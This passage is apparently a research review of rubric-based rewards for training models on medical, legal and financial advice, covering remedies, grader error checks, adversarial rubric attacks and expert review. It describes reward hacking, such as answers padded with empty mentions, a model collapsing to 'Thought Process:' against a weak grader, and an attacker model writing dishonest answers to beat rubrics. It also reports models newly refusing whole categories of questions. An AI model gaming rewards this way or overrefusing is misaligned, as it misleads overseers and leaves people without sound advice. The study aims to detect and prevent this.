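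Suppose the model writes four answers to the warfarin question, and two of them use a fixed template with headings and a summary. The four answers are equally good except that only the template answers meet the criterion "well organised". With the full rubric, the template answers get an advantage of +1 at every step and the others get −1. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being left out at each step, the template answers get +1 in half the steps and 0 in the rest, for an average of +0.5.

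Now suppose two answers are better than the others because they meet four more criteria about drug safety. At least one of the four criteria survives dropout in 15 of 16 steps, and GRPO turns any remaining difference into an advantage of +1, so these answers average about +0.94. Dropout halves the average advantage from the template but barely changes the average advantage from better content.

The template gets a higher average reward when rubric criteria overlap. If three criteria all cover good organisation, at least one remains in seven of eight steps, so the template's average is about +0.88. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which brings the average back to +0.5.

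For the same reason, dropout can weaken an essential criterion. If only one criterion requires the answer to tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, dropout ignores it in half the steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this. Their explanation is that dropout adds the most noise when an answer's lead depends on one criterion, though they present this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

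In their main experiment, GPT-4o mini graded Qwen3-8B's answers during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, scored the model on separate questions every 20 steps. The medical test was HealthBench Hard:

| Training questions | Rubric used | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Full | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | Half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
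| Science | Full | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | Half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and most of the unearned credit remained. In the medical runs, the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini credited and Claude rejected fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 percent. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. Block Dropout added another 0.8 points in medicine. The method needs no extra grader calls, but almost every version was run only once.

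### Training without a grader

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, remove the grader from training altogether. They use the fact that a model writes much better answers, as measured by the rubric, when it can read the rubric first. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on medical questions from 33 to 78. Training tries to make the model write that way without seeing the rubric:

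1. The model reads only the question and writes one answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the question, the rubric and the answer so far. At each position, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The algorithm moves the trained model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

The training loss is the average difference over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\; p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

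Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is the rubric, $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the answer to the man on warfarin has reached "For the pain, you can take". The trained model might give "ibuprofen" a 50 percent probability, while the copy, which is given the rubric, gives it 5 percent and favours "paracetamol". Training corrects the model at that word, whereas a rubric reward applies one score to the whole answer. The self-internalization gap uses a similar comparison, but only to monitor training.

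Across four models and two medical tests, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points, and GRPO with GPT-4o mini as grader raised them by 5.9. GPT-5.4 scored the answers. On questions like those used in training, self-distillation gained 8.8 points and GRPO gained 7.1. But on HealthBench, self-distillation gained 3.4 points and GRPO gained 4.8, so self-distillation carried over less well to rubrics from another source.

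Self-distillation seems to do less damage to accuracy than GRPO. The team had GPT-5.4 check the factual claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench questions. The average number of false claims per answer rose from 4.8 to 17.3 after GRPO and to 9.1 after self-distillation. The share of claims that were false rose from about 31 percent to 45 percent with GRPO and 35 percent with self-distillation. GPT-5.4 judged the claims from memory.

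On the medical questions, self-distillation avoided the roughly one million grader calls that GRPO needed. But GRPO with the stronger grader GPT-OSS-120B matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it by 3.3 points in science. The frozen copy also can't supply knowledge missing from both the model and the rubric, and it passes on the rubric's errors.

### Length penalties, KL penalties and early stopping

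Liu and colleagues also tested a length penalty with GPT-4o mini as the only grader. The average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations rose from 29.6 to 31.4. The test cut off answers at about 4,000 characters, and 43 percent of the unpenalised answers reached that limit, so part of the gain may come from fewer answers being cut off. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shorter answers did not restore the score on physicians' criteria. A strong KL penalty did restore it, but mainly by preventing the model from learning.

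Stopping early can work better than Rubric Dropout. In the science runs, the model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, while the dropout model's late average was 57.4. Even in medicine, the full-rubric model's peak of 31.2 was higher than the dropout model's late average of 30.1. These peaks are slightly inflated because each is the best of about 30 checks. A developer also needs a reliable way to recognise the peak, such as a stronger grader or the self-internalization gap. Early stopping also helps little when most of the damage comes early, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

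### Which remedy for which failure

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on medical tasks, but none on legal advice. In finance, Intuit used length and KL penalties without testing whether they improved the advice. No clinician, lawyer or financial expert assessed the trained models' answers in Intuit's study or in the studies of RaRE, RubricArmor, online elicitation, Rubric Dropout or self-distillation.

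| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unfixed | Tested on professional advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaRE | One grader credits what another rejects | Errors that both graders make | Medical |
| Checks for required content | Credit for missing information | Gaps in the rubric | Medical |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Faults that its own model can't recognise | Medical test after general training |
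| Online elicitation | Habits that appear during training | Vague new criteria, no deductions | No |
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that satisfy one fixed criterion | Most of the unearned credit | Medical |
| Self-distillation | Learning one grader's quirks | Errors in the rubric, missing knowledge | Medical |
| Length penalty | Padding | Poor advice in short answers | Medical, financial |
| KL penalty | Drifting far from the original model | Little learning if the penalty is strong | Medical, financial |
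| Early stopping | Decline late in training | Damage early in training | Medical |

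## What should be checked before such a reward is used?

A developer should test the rubric and the grader before training, track scores that aren't part of the reward during training, and afterwards have practising experts compare the model's answers with those it gave before training. No accepted standard sets out these steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, concludes that the field has yet to establish which clinical tasks LLM graders can be trusted with, and under what validation standards. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, only three of which used the grader's scores for training. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human experts, and 36 reported no test for bias.

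The table lists ten checks in the order a developer would run them. The last column separates existing practice from what is proposed here.

| Stage | Check | Failure it can catch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Experts review the rubric | Missing or badly weighted criteria | Common practice |
| Before | Measure the grader's two kinds of error separately | A grader that approves most failures | Some studies; by critical criterion and client group, proposed here |
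| Before | Edit answers and watch the reward | Points for empty mentions, no loss for missing advice | One study; as a pass-or-fail test, proposed here |
| Before | Have a model attack the rubric | Full marks for unsupported claims | Research benchmark; as a routine check, proposed here |
| During | Reference panel | Unearned credit | Research practice |
| During | Held-out criteria | Key advice buried or lost | Research practice |
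| During | Refusal rates by kind of question | A whole group of clients losing useful answers | Proposed here |
| During | Stopping rule fixed in advance | Decline that the training reward hides | Proposed here |
| After | Blind comparison by experts | Faults that no rubric or LLM grader detects | Known method, rare for these models |
| After | Study of decisions or outcomes | Advice that reads well but doesn't help | Known method, rare for these models |

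### Reviewing the rubric as a whole

Expert reviewers usually judge criteria one at a time, so a rubric can pass review with badly balanced weights. Reviewers should therefore also calculate the total score a few invented answers would get.

Rubric weights should be checked because they can give a right and a wrong answer the same score. *MedUPS* (2026) trains a model on uncommon medical cases with a reward from DeepSeek-Chat, which gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for being correct, specific, grounded in the case and complete. The weights are 3, 1, 2 and 1, for a maximum of 14 points. An answer with the wrong diagnosis can earn 6 points if it is as specific as the reference answer and invents no findings. An answer with the right diagnosis also earns 6 if it scores 0 on the other three criteria. The team chose the weights in advance to favour correctness and grounding, and didn't test how much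 they affect the trained model. A clinician could judge in a few minutes whether it is acceptable for these two answers to score the same.

### Measuring the grader's errors where they matter

*MedConsultBench* (2026) describes a typical check of a grader. Two board-certified clinicians mark the same answers with the same rubric as the grader, and the team calculates kappa between the grader's verdicts and the clinicians' settled ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends doing this separately for each criterion. It also helps to separate a grader's wrong approvals from its wrong rejections, as the *MAM-AI* team did:

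| Grader | Agreement with physicians (%) | Met criteria it accepts (%) | Unmet criteria it rejects (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 55.3 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 0.52 |
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, is Youden's J: the share of met criteria the grader accepts plus the share of unmet ones it rejects, minus 1. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random grading errors shrink the useful training signal in proportion to J, and at the same J, accepting unmet criteria does more harm than rejecting met ones. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts more than half of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 has the lowest agreement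 of the five but may well be a better source of rewards. J is only a first filter, though, because the model being trained can learn to trigger grading errors that depend on how an answer is worded.

The figures should then be broken down for critical criteria, such as telling someone to call an ambulance. If answers meet such a criterion 77 percent of the time, finding 100 failures requires about 435 answers. Experts can save time by writing failing answers themselves.

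The grader should also be tested across client groups. Li and colleagues suggest grading equivalent cases that differ only in details such as race, gender or income, and grading known errors that range from trivial to life-threatening. Only one of their 49 studies tested for demographic bias, and none tested whether the grader distinguished minor errors from severe ones. In law, the test cases might vary immigration status or place of residence. Li and colleagues also propose that a grader's scores should shift by less than 5 percent when the order of answers or the marking scale changes, and that the correlation between score and length should stay below 0.2 among answers of similar quality. They present these limits as starting points that nobody has yet validated on clinical tasks.

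Another quick test is to submit answers with no content to the grader. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B approved single symbols and stock openings 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6 percent of the time. When a model was trained against a grader with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### Editing answers and watching the reward

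Before training starts, a developer can find out what the reward pays for by changing answers in known ways. The team behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under four of the scoring methods they compared:

| Edit | Additive | Same criteria, grouped | Holistic | ProRubric |
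|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase row shows how much the reward changes when an answer's wording changes but its substance doesn't. Under additive scoring, deleting the key advice lowers the reward by no more than this amount. If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one empty mention scores about 6 points higher than the original. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test doesn't lower the reward, because no criterion penalizes it.

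None of the four methods penalises the missing advice heavily. With 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one would lower the score by 3.3 points, and even the largest loss here is only 2.2. One possible reason is that graders infer the advice from the rest of the answer, an error Mahmoud and colleagues found often.

The test can also show whether a fix works, such as the team's extra criterion on relevance and scope. The grader marked this criterion as unmet for 54.0 percent of the original answers. Removing the key sentence raised the share to 57.1 percent, but paraphrasing alone raised it to 56.3 percent, so the criterion barely detected the missing advice. It did detect padding, as adding terms from the rubric raised the share to 81.7 percent.

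An expert should first mark the key advice in each answer, which might be the court deadline for the tenant facing eviction, or the loss of a guaranteed income for the man with the pension. The reward passes only if deleting that advice lowers the score clearly more than a paraphrase does, and by more than any empty addition can raise it. Additive scoring fails this test outright. ProRubric also fails, because an empty mention raises the score as much as the missing advice lowers it.

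Passing the test wouldn't guarantee a good result, because its edits cover only faults that someone thought of. The team later found that adding correct but unrequested material earned 22.7 points under additive scoring in medicine, three times as much as an empty mention. It also earned 10.8 points in science, 17.9 in everyday dialogue and 18.9 in writing. Nobody has run the test on legal or financial rubrics.

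### Attacking the rubric

A language model told to cheat can find faults that a fixed list of edits misses. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks around questions that the supplied evidence can't settle, so an honest answer has to say so. Each task comes with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence doesn't support. The test has four steps:

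1. The model being tested writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Nobody tells it that the question is unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

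The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. In one task, the answer must give a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

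Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8 percent of the rubrics written by Opus 5, the best of eleven models, and 26 percent of those by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the success rate ranged from 36 to 98 percent across models. All 45 attacks failed against rubrics taken directly from the certificates, so sound rubrics are possible for these tasks. But the test favours those rubrics, because the same certificates were used to determine which answers were dishonest.

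A generic rubric that asked for decisive answers and penalised hedging failed on 64 percent of the difficult tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make. Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, lowering the attacker's success rate from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the change for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

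How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the type of question. For three older Claude models, attacks succeeded on 52 to 60 percent of tasks with too little evidence, 16 to 24 percent of tasks with conflicting sources, and none of the tasks with a false premise. Insufficient evidence is common in professional advice, for example when a client asks whether she will win her case.

The success rate also depends heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker and kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the success rate was 33.3 percent with Opus 5, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. In a separate sample, one of the researchers agreed with the original checker on 38 of 40 answers, but the test was small and had only one rater. Results also varied between rubrics for the same task. In 27 of the 45 difficult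 tasks, some of the six rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attack and others didn't. A developer should therefore test several rubrics per question and have an expert settle the disputed cases.

The rubrics did much better without an attacker. A model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. In five tasks, none of its answers was honest, but in the other 13, the answer with the highest rubric score always was. Choosing by rubric score therefore produced a dishonest answer in 27.8 percent of tasks, compared with 44.4 percent for a random choice. This fits the earlier finding that imitating the best of six ordinary answers did no harm.

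Training falls between these two conditions. The model can't read the rubric, but it can learn what earns points over hundreds of updates. Qin and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these rubrics, so we can't predict from the attack rates how often a model would find the same faults during training.

A rubric could also resist attacks by rewarding every refusal to answer. To check for this, the team included 48 questions that the evidence does answer. Rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer above a needless refusal and a confident mistake in all 144 cases. The generic rubric also passed, so this check catches only very crude faults.

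### What to track during training

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training reward does not show when the advice stops improving. A reference panel like theirs, which scored 300 answers every 25 steps, can detect this and also measure the exploitation rate. Held-out criteria should differ in kind from the training rubric, as HealthBench's consensus criteria do, or they will reward the same habits. An agent that reads the logs, like Wang and colleagues', can help explain a sudden change.

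Refusals should be counted separately because Yue and Vance observed refusals across whole categories of questions. A developer could group a fixed set of questions by disease, legal status or type of client, and record how often the model declines or only refers the person elsewhere. Each group's rate should then be compared with the untrained model's rate for the same group.

The developer should write down the stopping rule before the first run. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away a bad result or pick the best of many noisy checks. One possible rule is to score the model on the held-out criteria at steps 10, 25 and 50, then every 50 steps, and to stop if its score falls more than 5 points below the untrained model's. In the repeated runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this rule would have stopped additive scoring and also ProRubric, which had lost 5.5 points by step 50.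 If a run stops this early, the developer should improve the reward rather than look for a better stopping point.

The questions used for this decision can't also serve as the final test. The training run is also worth repeating. Three runs with the same additive reward, trained on science questions, scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4 on a science exam, so a developer who trained only once could have seen any of these scores.

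### Blind comparison and real decisions

After training, practising experts should compare the trained and untrained models' answers to new questions, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. They should say which answer they would rather a patient or client received, and separately record anything that could cause harm. Experts should also repeat the earlier check of the grader's errors on the trained model's answers, since *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring these errors at both the start and end of training.

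Language models can't replace the experts here. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models graded science answers without a rubric and came to opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in almost 99 percent of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90 percent.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) shows that a blind review is practical. Three board-certified physicians practised on 20 examples, then scored model outputs for 200 questions without knowing which model had produced them. They scored accuracy, use of evidence and safety. The questions varied in topic and difficulty, and included some that the team's model had got wrong. The physicians agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.81.

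Developers sometimes offer a benchmark score instead. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report that their company's clinical assistant, DR. INFO, scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. In one of their worked examples, a clinician describes a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen level keeps dropping. The assistant's answer doesn't give a clear, early emergency referral, yet it scores 0.5 out of 1.

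Even a good expert review shows only how answers look to experts, so the last step is to check what people do with the advice. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment by OpenAI and Penda Health in which clinicians using an AI tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Those figures measure the effect of the whole tool, not of a particular training reward. To measure the reward's effect, a trial could give one group the model trained with it and another group the same model without that training. For legal advice, the outcome might be whether tenants replied to the court in time.

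### How many cases are enough?

Suppose experts review a model's answers to 300 emergencies and find that it never misses one. If the true rate of missed emergencies is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the model could still miss about 1 emergency in 100. A service that receives 10,000 emergency messages a year would then miss about 100 of them. For other sample sizes, a quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases:

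| Emergencies reviewed, none missed | Highest compatible rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |

Only emergencies count towards these numbers. Just under a tenth of HealthBench's conversations concern emergency referrals, so a random sample of 300 would include about 29. If the model handled all 29 correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 10 percent. The cases must also be varied, because testing 300 versions of the same chest pain would show little about how the model handles meningitis. To support the same claim for each of five client groups, a developer needs 300 emergencies from each group.

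The same reasoning applies to published results. In Ahmadi and colleagues' study, the clinician labelled only one of 56 answers unsafe, but the true rate could be as high as 8 percent.

Measuring which model experts prefer takes fewer cases, but still more than a few. With 200 pairs of answers that have a clear winner, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so if experts prefer the trained model in 55 percent of them, the two models may be equally good.

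### The objection of cost

This procedure requires some of the expert work that developers use LLM graders to avoid paying for, but the experts judge only a sample rather than every training answer. If two experts both spend 30 seconds on each of 435 verdicts and five minutes on each of 300 pairs of answers, they will work less than 60 hours in total. Having a physician grade the answers in *InfiMed-ORBIT*'s screening step alone would have taken more than 550 hours.

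The automatic checks are cheap. Editing 300 answers in five ways gives 1,800 answers to grade, including the originals. Qin and colleagues' comparison of three checkers required 270 judgements and cost $2.99. At that price per judgement, having a panel of three models judge 300 answers on 30 criteria each would cost about $300 per check, or about $5,400 for 18 checks. Running the automatic checks first also keeps experts from spending time on a reward that would fail those checks.

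The objection is stronger against outcome studies and reviews of thousands of rare cases, which a small developer may be unable to afford. That developer can still limit how the product is used, for instance by offering it only to professionals who check its advice before acting on it. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a busy professional may miss the same omission the grader missed.

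### What the rules require

The rules on medical, legal and financial advice mostly cover the finished product or the professional who uses it. None of the texts below sets a test for a training reward.

In the United States, whether medical software counts as a device depends mainly on its intended use. Li and colleagues put triage support and medication alerts in their highest risk tier, where oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may apply. The FDA guidance most relevant to the reward covers predetermined change control plans. These optional plans let a manufacturer get advance authorisation for later changes to an AI device by describing how it will retrain and evaluate the model. That description could include a new rubric reward. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed discussed FDA classification, approval or liability.

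The EU's AI Act covers the reward only through a documentation requirement. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state what the system is designed to optimise for, which would cover a rubric score. Li and colleagues describe medical AI as high-risk under the Act, but for medical devices this depends on whether the device needs an outside assessment. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2024 list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and tools that help judges apply the law, but not ordinary legal or investment advice, so a chatbot that advises tenants would probably fall outside it.

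Professional bodies hold their members responsible for how they use AI. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), lawyers should understand the capabilities and limits of their AI tools and check the output as far as the task requires. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), the US brokerage regulator FINRA reminded firms that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. A lawyer or broker who follows this guidance may catch a bad answer, but would usually have no way of knowing which rubric was used to train the model. People who ask a chatbot directly have no professional checking the answers.
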